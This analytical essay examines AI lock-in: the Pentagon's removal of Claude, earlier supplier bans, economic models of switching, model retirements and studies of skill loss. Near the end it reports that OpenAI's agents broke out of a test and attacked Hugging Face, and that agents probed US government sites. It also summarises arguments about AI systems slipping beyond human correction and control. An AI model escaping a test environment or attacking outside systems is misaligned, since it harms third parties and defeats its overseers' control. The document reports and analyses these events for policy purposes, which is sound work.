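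Sankar's claim is also narrower than it sounds, because staff could have lost weeks rebuilding workflows without any visible effect on military operations. That would fit both his account and the one Reuters published in March. To test the claim, the department would need to compare how long analysts took and how often they were wrong before, during and after the change. Comparing Claude with later versions of ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of the change, since six months of progress could make almost any new model look better than an old one.

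One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. Part of that gap came from the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which the official was using. It didn't let users build agents or connect the models to their email.

Even the claim that use had ceased may need qualifying. On November 20 an interviewer on the business channel CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an article about the interview, quotes his answer as "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He may have been speaking loosely, but his answer does not rule out other uses.

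The most likely exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding security flaws. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. In May, Michael described Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government. Seventeen former national security officials mentioned the Pentagon's continuing interest in the model when they asked the appeals court to reconsider in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A department that removes a supplier's general model but still wants its specialised one may have no good substitute for the latter.

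In every account, other models took over Claude's work, and the department went from relying on one supplier to using several. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. The next swap should be easier if staff keep more than one model tested and approved. But the case provides very little evidence about running these systems without AI, as opposed to changing suppliers. The only reported example of working without AI is the searches staff did in Excel in March.

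### What happened to the code Claude had written

Davies ordered the removal of Anthropic's products, but it isn't clear whether the order covers code Claude had already written. There could be a lot of it, since several people told Reuters that Pentagon developers used Claude Code widely.

In March Taft advised contractors that software they had built with Claude for defence contracts "may need to be disclosed or unwound", because a contractor might otherwise sign an inaccurate certificate. The firm was describing a legal risk and did not cite an order to remove code. The questionnaires that Mayer Brown saw in July asked whether any product was "powered by or integrated with" Anthropic's technology. That wording clearly covers a program that calls Claude, but probably not a payroll program that Claude wrote in 2025 and that runs without it. A contractor who could face prosecution for a false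 answer may still prefer to disclose the payroll program.

The standard contract clause forbids contractors to provide or use banned products "as part of the performance of the contract". Writing new code with Claude for such a contract seems to break this rule, but it is less clear whether running code Claude has already written does. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove all Anthropic products because the limits are uncertain. In October, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reported that the department had told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from some of what they deliver. It is still unclear whether code that Claude wrote counts as one of those products.

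Contractors may also struggle to confirm that their software contains no open-source components from Anthropic, according to Financial Express. Bun is one example, because Anthropic owns it and Claude translated its code. A contractor could run its website on Bun without having an Anthropic account or ever using Claude.

Whether the old code should be removed depends on the reason for the ban. The appeals court relied on the risk that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse military tasks, which finished code doesn't pose. But in his March 2 memo, Michael also warned that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. If he feared that these would affect the software Claude wrote, the department would have to audit that code as well as switch off the model. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, as Herbert Smith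 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. There is no public account of a department-wide search for code that Claude wrote.

Maven is a partial exception, since one of Reuters' sources expected Palantir to rebuild parts that used prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. Palantir may have had to do this because those parts were tuned to Claude's behaviour. Replacing a model can make existing code useless even if nobody objects to where the code came from.

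### Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky

The United States had ordered the removal of suppliers before, but only foreign ones. In 2020 Congress set up a $1.9 billion programme to pay smaller telephone and internet companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which it considered a security risk. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, approved 126 applications with estimated costs of $4.98 billion, or about $40 million each, and could at first pay only around 40% of the cost. Many companies said they could not finish without the rest. In December 2024, almost five years after passing the law, Congress allowed the commission to borrow another $3.08 billion.

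Kaspersky is a Russian antivirus company. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find its products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin removing them. Two months later a department official told Congress that about 15% of the agencies that had reported back had found Kaspersky products. Congress then banned the company's products from all federal systems, starting in October 2018.

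| | Claude at the Pentagon | Huawei and ZTE equipment | Kaspersky in federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2026 | March 2020 | September 2017 |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year from a company's first payment, with extensions | 90 days to begin, full ban after about a year |
| Time taken | About 7 months, by the department's account | Many companies unfinished after almost 5 years | About a year until the full ban |
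| Cost | No published total | $4.98 billion (estimate) | No comparable total |
| Replacement | Other AI models | Other makers' equipment | Other security software |

The Pentagon removed Claude far faster than telephone companies removed Huawei's equipment, partly because it didn't have to replace hardware on towers. The telephone companies had to buy new radios, send crews to remote sites and keep customers connected during the work. The Pentagon could reach other suppliers' models over networks it already had, and much of the work was changing and testing software. Money also made a difference, since the telephone companies were small and had to wait for Congress to provide funds, while the Pentagon has one of the largest budgets in the world.

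The comparison is less favourable to AI than it looks because the cost figure is missing. The Pentagon's bill would include staff hours spent rebuilding workflows, duplicate testing, and whatever contractors charge for the change. Some of the cost may appear only later and under other headings, because Mayer Brown advised contractors to document extra labour and delays so that they could claim compensation.

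Antivirus software is the closer technical match, because agencies could install a rival product in its place. But antivirus products all do roughly the same job, and few offices build procedures around a particular one. A general model can do hundreds of jobs in one department, and staff may have tuned it separately for each.

Homeland Security's directive against Kaspersky explicitly exempted Kaspersky code that other companies had built into their own products. Congress went further and banned anything that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". Agencies could comply with the directive by looking for a brand name, but to comply with the ban they had to know what was inside other suppliers' products. A government that wanted to remove everything a distrusted model had written would face the harder search, because the model's name usually appears nowhere in the finished product.

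## How dependence on AI builds up and locks in

The Pentagon could remove Claude because other suppliers' models were ready to take over its work. Many operators would find it harder to remove an AI model. Lock-in means that leaving a technology or supplier would take more money or effort than its users are willing to spend, even if they would choose differently when starting over.

An operator can be locked in to one version of a model, for example because its fraud thresholds suit only that version. It can be locked in to a supplier if it has built its work around that company's tools. It is locked in to AI itself if its staff can no longer run or maintain the system without a model, even if they could switch models within a week. Developers now switch models so easily that lock-in to a supplier looks fairly weak, but the same ease helps them keep relying on AI.

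### How chance can decide a market

The best-known model of lock-in comes from economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two technologies compete for buyers, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience leads to improvements.

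Suppose the technologies are two coding tools, A and B. A team gets a value of 10 from the tool it prefers and 7.5 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier team that chose the same tool. The first six teams might arrive like this:

| Team | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
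| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 11.5 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth team chooses A even though it prefers B, and every later team will also choose A. Once one tool leads by three teams, the market is locked in, which in this example takes nine teams on average. Which tool wins depends only on the order in which the teams happen to arrive.

A subsidy slightly above 0.5 would have persuaded the sixth team to choose B. By the eleventh team, it would have to exceed 5.5. Because the gap keeps growing, ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to reverse lock-in, as Arthur found.

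The market can also settle on the worse tool. Suppose each adoption adds 1.5 to the value of B but only 1 to the value of A. If the first three teams all prefer A, which has a one in eight chance, every later team chooses A too. After 20 teams have chosen A, the next team that prefers A gets a value of 30 from it, but would have gotten 37.5 from B if those 20 teams had chosen B.

Arthur's examples included the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout he considered inefficient for modern typing. Other economists dispute that example and doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology. The model shows that this can happen but can't establish how often.

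### Which assumptions hold for coding tools

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) lists the simplifying assumptions of an earlier version of the model. Each buyer chooses once and then keeps the technology in the form it had that day. Nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can set their prices to attract buyers.

Neither assumption fits coding tools well. A developer can choose a different model for the next request. Suppliers set prices, but they also change or retire models, so a customer usually can't keep the version it chose.

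Coding agents partly show increasing returns to adoption. A popular tool gets more feedback from users, and developers share advice about it. But many of the benefits of adoption also reach competing tools. A team that writes an AGENTS.md instruction file for one agent can use it with several others, and better automated tests help any agent that works on the code. Adoption therefore raises the value of coding agents in general at least as clearly as it raises the value of any single one.

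Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption level off. That seems to describe competing coding models better than his main case, in which one technology takes the whole market.

Switching costs are another possible source of lock-in, and they don't require increasing returns. They include the work of retraining staff, rewriting prompts and testing the replacement. An operator gains from a switch if

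(value of the new model per month − value of the old one) × months of use > cost of switching

Suppose a rival's model would save the payments operator €20,000 a month and switching would cost €300,000. The operator would have to use the new model for more than 15 months to save money overall. If it expects a better model within six months, it may reasonably wait.

These costs are low for a developer who picks models from a menu, but can be high for an operator whose system has hundreds of prompts and thresholds. When a supplier retires the old model, the operator has to pay for much of the adaptation and testing anyway. Changing supplier then adds less cost, so a retirement can be a good time to switch.

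### How easily developers change models

In September 2026, 61% of the Copilot users who chose their own model used more than one, up from 50% in May, according to @IT's account of GitHub's annual report. Customers on paid plans used 47 models, up from 29, and no model received as much as 25% of requests.

Market shares can also change fast. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that Grok 4.5's share of users in the coding tool Cursor rose by 11.2 percentage points between June and July 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 11.4 points in Copilot over the same month. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a technology that falls far enough behind never catches up.

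Shared standards make some of this switching possible. JetBrains (2026), which makes code editors, reports that its users can add dozens of agents through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to editors. JetBrains benefits if developers stay in its editors whichever agent they use.

GitHub's figures are weaker evidence about suppliers than they first appear. Someone who uses Claude Sonnet for simple work and Claude Opus for hard problems counts as using several models, although both come from Anthropic. One supplier's models could also together receive well over 25% of requests. The 61% excludes people who can't choose their model. According to GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026), its software selects the model for users on those plans.

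Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with strong lock-in to a single coding model. They are much weaker evidence about systems that call a model while they run, because changing the model in such a system can require work that Copilot users don't have to do, such as recalibrating a fraud check. A developer who reaches every model through Copilot may come to depend on GitHub instead of on any one model.

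Having several suppliers protects an operator only from events that affect the suppliers separately. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of being unavailable in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are unavailable is about one in 8,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a law or security crisis stops the use of all three, the risk of losing every model is about 80 times higher. Adding a fourth supplier would barely reduce it.

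### When the supplier withdraws first

On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed November 12 as the cut-off date, which gave developers 76 days, and refused to supply future models in the meantime.

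Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could still have connected Cursor to OpenAI through their own accounts or a cloud provider, but Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) warned that several of Cursor's most convenient features worked only with models that Cursor supplied. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

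The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that included its most advanced model, Astra. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

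Developers who moved away in the autumn therefore prepared for an event that didn't occur, though they could not have known that. In *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC expected the dispute to push suppliers to tie their models more closely to their own coding tools. If IDC is right, switching could become harder than it was in September 2026.

Users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model for 18 days in 2026, when it was suspended. A developer could use another model in the meantime, but a system with runtime dependence would need a tested substitute or enough people to do the model's work. In the earlier payments example, a model scores 10,000 unusual transfers an hour, so 4.3 million would go unscored over 18 days. To check them all by hand at 20 an hour per person, the operator would need 500 people on duty around the clock instead of the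 usual 30.

Scheduled model retirements affect far more users. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that it would remove six models from Copilot on September 1, including four versions of Claude that it wanted customers to replace with newer ones. Most people who use Copilot in an editor need only choose another model from the menu.

The change can be more disruptive for programs that call a model directly. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and several related models from its programming interface on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after GPT-5's release. From then on, a program that requests GPT-5 gets an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day. Some replacements reject settings that GPT-5 accepted, so changing the model's name in the code isn't always enough.

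Switching models can also change the price. Suppose a company sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million back. At list prices it pays $450. OpenAI's recommended replacement would cost $1,500, while a smaller new model would cost $150. The company can save money if the smaller model is good enough, but it has to test that first.

Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The program keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost can change. For a critical system, this may be worse than an error, because nobody may notice that fraud scores, for example, now mean something different.

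If every model lasted 16 months, an operator running the payments system for 30 years would have to change models about 22 times. Because suppliers retire models, lasting lock-in to one version is almost impossible when the model runs on the supplier's own servers. These changes give the operator regular practice in replacing models, but not in working without one.

### Code that needs agents to maintain it

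Lock-in to AI as such depends on whether people could take over the work. For maintenance, a rough measure is

engineers short = (lines of code ÷ lines one engineer can maintain without AI) − engineers employed

Suppose one engineer can maintain 200,000 lines, so the payments system's original 10 million lines need 50 engineers. After five years the system has 16.1 million lines and would need about 81. If the operator has meanwhile used agents to cut its staff to 40, it is 41 engineers short. If those 40 know the code less well and can each maintain only 150,000 lines, the shortage grows to 67.

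Each of these changes makes it more expensive to stop using AI, which gives the operator more reason to keep using agents. Those agents can then add more code and further reduce the need for staff.

Good evidence links agents to large volumes of code. Among repositories created on GitHub in 2026, those with configuration files for agents had eight times as many commits on average as those without, @IT reports. Part of the gap may exist because active projects are more likely to set up agents. A commit also doesn't necessarily add to the code that needs maintaining, since it may replace or delete lines.

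People may also respond to the volume of code by having AI do more of the checking. GitHub reported that use of its AI-assisted code review and its main security product each grew by more than 90% in a year. Once a team relies on AI to review AI-written code, removing the reviewing model also slows the writing.

Teams are also arranging their code to suit agents. TypeScript was the main language in 35% of the repositories created in 2026 that showed signs of agent use, compared with 24% of the others. When nobody specifies a language, agents use a narrower range than people do, most often choosing TypeScript. This pattern could reinforce itself, because more TypeScript code gives later models more examples to learn from.

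This doesn't have to make the code harder for people to maintain. TypeScript catches some mistakes before a program runs, which helps human programmers too, and a good instruction file for an agent can also help a new colleague learn the project. The danger is greater if a team stops maintaining explanations for people or lets agents produce thousands of similar files that only another agent can search in reasonable time. GitHub's figures don't show how common these practices are.

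### Fewer junior programmers

An operator that wants to work without AI in ten years has to train people now. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined records from a large American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown.

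AI may explain part of that fall, since it can do many of the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners. But technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The researchers tried to separate the effects of AI from those of shocks to individual companies, but they could not run an experiment.

The effect on maintenance would come late. Suppose an operator has 40 senior engineers. Four leave each year, and four juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. If the operator halves its intake of juniors today, the number of seniors stays at 40 for five years, then falls by two a year, reaching 30 ten years from now. The managers who cut the intake to save money might have left before anyone noticed the shortage.

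The juniors who do get hired may learn with AI from the start. Almost 80% of new GitHub users tried Copilot in their first week, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). That doesn't mean they depend on it, so researchers have tested what people learn when they use AI tools.

### A trial of learning with AI

The clearest evidence on programmers comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 regular Python users to learn Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly gave about half of them a chat assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could see their code and write a full solution on request.

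Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest for finding errors, a skill people need to check AI-written code.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Writing questions to the assistant took up much of the time that some participants might have saved.

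The difference in scores was about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed bell curves, someone who worked by hand would outscore someone from the AI group about 70% of the time. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger, but it is unlikely to be zero.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six patterns:

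| How participants used AI | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began alone, then relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 24% | 31 minutes |

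These averages are much less reliable than the main result. Each pattern covers only about four people on average. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

The trial has other limits. It tested people minutes after they first saw Trio, so it can't show what they would remember after a year of daily use. Participants chatted with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Handing the task to a modern agent would probably save more time, but it might also leave people with less reason to read the code. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The result is somewhat more credible because it goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and runs the programme on which Shen did the work.

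### Later tests of skill

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a later experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI assistance available on request, and finally without help again. Making the assistance cheaper led them to use it more, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. The first round helps account for differences in ability, but people who find a puzzle hard are still more likely to ask for help.

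Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold for users linked to the teams at two major programming competitions. Among newer programmers who reached one of those competitions, those who shifted more towards AI-like practice tended to do better in contests that banned AI.

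One explanation is that strong students use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practice. The study can't prove this because the researchers inferred AI use from patterns in people's records. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that everyone who uses AI loses skill.

The programming studies measure whether people gain new skills, but an operator also needs to know whether experienced staff lose the skills they have. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

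It is unclear how far this applies to whole industries. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' data show how people use the skills they already have, while small experiments show how people learn. Neither measures learning on the scale at which people now use AI, and the paper does not claim that AI is eroding skills at that scale. An operator has enough evidence to justify testing its own staff, but not enough to assume that they have forgotten how to program.

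### What it is worth to be able to leave

Keeping people in practice and manual procedures ready costs money every year, even if the operator never withdraws the AI. Suppose a fully integrated AI system yields 10 a period and costs 30 to withdraw, while a removable design yields 8 and costs 5. The system runs for two periods, and the operator might have to withdraw the AI at the start of the second. If so, the operator earns nothing in that period and pays the withdrawal cost.

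| | Total without withdrawal | Total with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Full integration | 20 | −20 |
| Removable design | 16 | 3 |

If p is the probability of withdrawal, the expected results are

full integration = 20 − 40p

removable design = 16 − 13p

The removable design is better when 27p is greater than 4, so when the probability p is above about 15%. At 5%, full integration is better, with 18 against about 15.4 for the removable design. At 30%, full integration is worse, with 8 against 12.1.

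The probability of having to leave depends on whether the operator would be leaving a model version, a supplier or AI altogether. Suppliers retire models so often that an operator is almost certain to lose any particular version, so designing for easy replacement is clearly worthwhile. Losing a supplier is less likely, but the Pentagon's ban and the Cursor dispute are reasons to take it seriously. Nobody has good data on the chance of having to give up AI altogether. An operator could sensibly pay for two interchangeable models and still decide that a full staff of human replacements is too expensive.

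A firm may also ignore costs that fall on others. If a payments system fails while AI is being withdrawn from it, shops lose sales and employees get their wages late. If the operator pays only a third of the cost of withdrawal under either design, it prefers full integration until the probability of withdrawal reaches about 39%.

At a probability of 25%, for example, the operator expects 15 from full integration and 13.6 from the removable design, so it chooses full integration and gains 1.4. Counting everyone's costs, full integration is worth 10 and the removable design 12.75, so that choice results in an overall loss of 2.75.

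Competition makes this worse, because a firm that accepts a yield of 8 has to compete with rivals that earn 10. The cost of 30 may also be an underestimate if many firms have to withdraw at once and compete for the same few engineers. Some firms can't estimate the cost because they don't know where they use AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI's Emerging Vendor Risks* describes companies where Claude spread through experiments by individual teams, without a central decision to adopt it.

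### Exit plans and procurement rules

Regulators can make firms pay more attention to these costs. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must document the plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Their contracts must allow for a transition period.

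The Act is the strongest of these rules because it requires testing, but firms have some freedom over how to test. A tabletop discussion is much weaker evidence than moving live work to a substitute. A bank can also satisfy the Act by planning to replace one AI model with another. The exit duties apply to services, so they cover a coding agent the bank pays for but probably not the code the agent has already written.

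The United Kingdom's regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, puts duties on the suppliers themselves. A supplier designated by the Treasury must be able to support an orderly end to its service, including a transfer to someone else. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and it called for stress tests that cover AI. These duties will not make it easier to leave an AI supplier until the Treasury designates one.

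In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. Its memo covers the right to move data and models, the transfer of knowledge and clear pricing. It does not apply to national security systems, so it would not have prepared the Pentagon to remove Claude from classified networks. Such terms can stop a supplier from holding on to an agency's data, but they can't provide staff who know how to work without the model.

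The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses decommissioning more directly in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The framework advises organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and to assign responsibility for switching off those that don't perform as intended. The advice is sound but voluntary and general, with no time limit for removal or required level of service afterwards.

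None of these four measures has a published test in which a critical system kept working after its AI was removed. The Pentagon's removal comes closest to a full-scale exercise, but it tested only a change of supplier.

### Fallback models and drills

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, protects an operator from a supplier retiring the model or cutting off access. TecAdmin points out that such a model on a company's own server "never gets retired", so the operator can keep the exact version it has tested for as long as the hardware lasts. The operator needs enough computing power to run the model and must regularly test this fallback with its own prompts and thresholds. The approach seems workable, since the Pentagon's reported substitutes for Claude included downloadable models, but it reduces dependence only on the supplier, not on AI.

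Only a drill without AI tests whether people could take over. To test runtime dependence, the operator could switch off the fraud model for part of the traffic and measure how many transfers staff check and how many frauds they miss. To test maintenance dependence, it could ask a team to correct faults for two weeks without coding agents, then compare the team's speed and errors with its usual results. The operator should run the first drills on a copy of the system, because a drill on the live system could interrupt real payments.

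In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If programmers lose skills in the same way, drills should include finding a fault in a part of the system they don't know, because writing simple code alone would not reveal the most serious losses.

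No operator of a critical system appears to have published the results of a drill without coding agents. A two-week drill would not reveal everything, because staff can postpone the hardest work until the agents return. But it would replace the guess of 200,000 lines per engineer with a measurement, and repeating it every year would show whether the number was falling.

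## Whether a society could withdraw AI from its infrastructure

An operator that is locked in to AI can still leave if it finds enough money, staff and time. A whole society might not be able to, according to an argument that has four steps when applied to infrastructure:

1. AI comes to write and run most critical systems.
2. People can no longer maintain these systems without AI.
3. No company or country will pay to remove AI while its rivals keep the benefits.
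4. The power to withdraw AI therefore disappears without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Where the argument comes from

The steps come from several authors, who were mostly writing about society in general. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the last two in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or low reported crime, and grow too complex for people to correct. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people get richer for a while, so most people may never agree that something has gone wrong. Christiano doubts that people could withstand many automated systems failing at once unless they had first made a large, possibly very expensive effort to depend on them less.

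Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI do what people intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if developers solve that problem for each system. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and military service, and that need weakens as AI takes over the work. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose business to those that don't. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, sometimes before AI can do the job, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

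*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) looks further ahead, to AI that can do essentially all the work people do. It argues that such AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. In the past, foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or values have brought institutions down. AI running an institution could keep exact copies of the institution's goals and would not die of old age. The paper claims that this kind of stability is feasible, not that it will happen. It uses "lock-in" in a stronger sense than economists do, to mean a state that others can't change even if they are willing to pay.

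### How fast AI spreads, and how skills could return

If a society switched off every AI model, the code already in its critical systems would keep running. In the slow-changing version of the payments system, where AI writes 75% of new and rewritten lines, the AI-written share would pass half only in the 28th year, or in the 18th if AI wrote every new line. A model-driven rewrite could shorten this to months.

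Runtime dependence can build up much faster, because an operator can connect a model to an old system within weeks. Systems that depend on a model at runtime would also fail first in a withdrawal. Nobody has published a reliable count of critical systems that would fail without a model, so the claim that AI will run most critical systems is a forecast.

The evidence on skills is mixed. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned less with AI help, but in the open-source projects that researchers have followed, people still make most of the later changes to code written by agents. A society can also recover lost skills if enough people are left to teach them. The US Naval Academy largely stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It could do so because the instruments, the tables and people who knew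 the method still existed.

A simple model shows how much the number of remaining experts matters. Suppose each engineer who can maintain critical systems without AI trains one more every two years, and the new engineers then train others. The number doubles every two years, so

years needed = 2 × log₂(engineers needed ÷ engineers left)

If a country needs 50,000 such engineers and has 20,000, it can make up the shortage in less than three years. If it has only 1,000, it needs about 11 years, and if it has 10, nearly 25. Real training would be less regular, and a trusted AI model could speed it up by explaining old code. But by this estimate, a society loses the option of a quick withdrawal long before it loses the skill completely.

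### Who would pay for removal

The claim that nobody will pay to remove AI is strongest when the dangers cross borders. Suppose ten countries use AI in their power grids, and removing it costs each country 5. Each removal lowers the risk of an international disaster, and that reduction is worth 1 to every country, including the one that acts. A country that acts alone pays 5 and gains 1, but if all ten act, each pays 5 and gains 10. Each country would do even better by keeping its own AI while the other nine remove theirs, because it would gain 9 and pay nothing.

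In general, this problem arises when

b < c < n × b

where c is the cost of removal to one actor, b is what one removal is worth to each actor, and n is the number of actors. If b is greater than c, a self-interested actor removes the AI without waiting for anyone else. A bank that finds a dangerous flaw in its own fraud model is in that position.

Governments can solve the problem within their borders by imposing the same rule on every company, but solving it between countries requires an agreement. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Christiano expected states to reason this way. But the United States and China also agreed that week to share information about AI dangers, which a later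 agreement on removal would require.

### The year-2000 repairs

Governments and companies have searched the world's software for a hidden flaw once before. Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. A bank's program might then calculate a century of interest, or a factory's controller might reject a valid date.

US federal agencies followed a guide that divided year 2000 repairs into five phases: raising awareness, listing systems and ranking them by importance, correcting the code, testing it, and putting it into use. Engineers could expand each two-digit year to four digits, but they then also had to change every file and program that exchanged dates. A cheaper fix kept the two digits and had the program read, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. Some companies rehired retired programmers who knew the old languages. In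 late 1998, national coordinators from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations, and the US Congress limited the legal liability of companies that shared information about their readiness.

The US Commerce Department estimated that fixing the Year 2000 computer bug cost the United States about $100 billion over several years, or roughly 1% of one year's national output. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion of that. Estimates of the worldwide cost started at around $300 billion, but they were rough, partly because companies replaced old computers at the same time and counted some of that expense as repairs.

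Very little failed on January 1, 2000. One of the more serious faults was in a British hospital laboratory, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from a Down's syndrome screening test, and staff did not notice for several months.

People still disagree about whether the programme was worth the money. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that prepared much less also had few serious failures, and argue that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders reply that engineers found many real faults in testing, and that countries that did little relied less on computers or used software that others had already repaired. Both sides could be right, since the faults were real but operators could have fixed many of the minor ones afterwards at lower cost.

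The year-2000 programme is good evidence that a society can audit a huge amount of embedded code within a few years. It is weaker evidence that a society could remove AI, because operators had a known flaw to look for and a fixed deadline. Each also had its own reason to pay, since a bank that skipped the work risked its own accounts, and for most operators b was greater than c in the formula. An operator that removes AI gives up something useful and may have no known flaw to search for. Many of the year-2000 repairs were also temporary, and some programs that used the cheaper fix failed in 2020, when their range of years ran out.

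### What happened when AI developers paused

In 2026 two leading AI developers stopped part of their own work. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, the company also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release.

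OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so customers seem to have noticed little.

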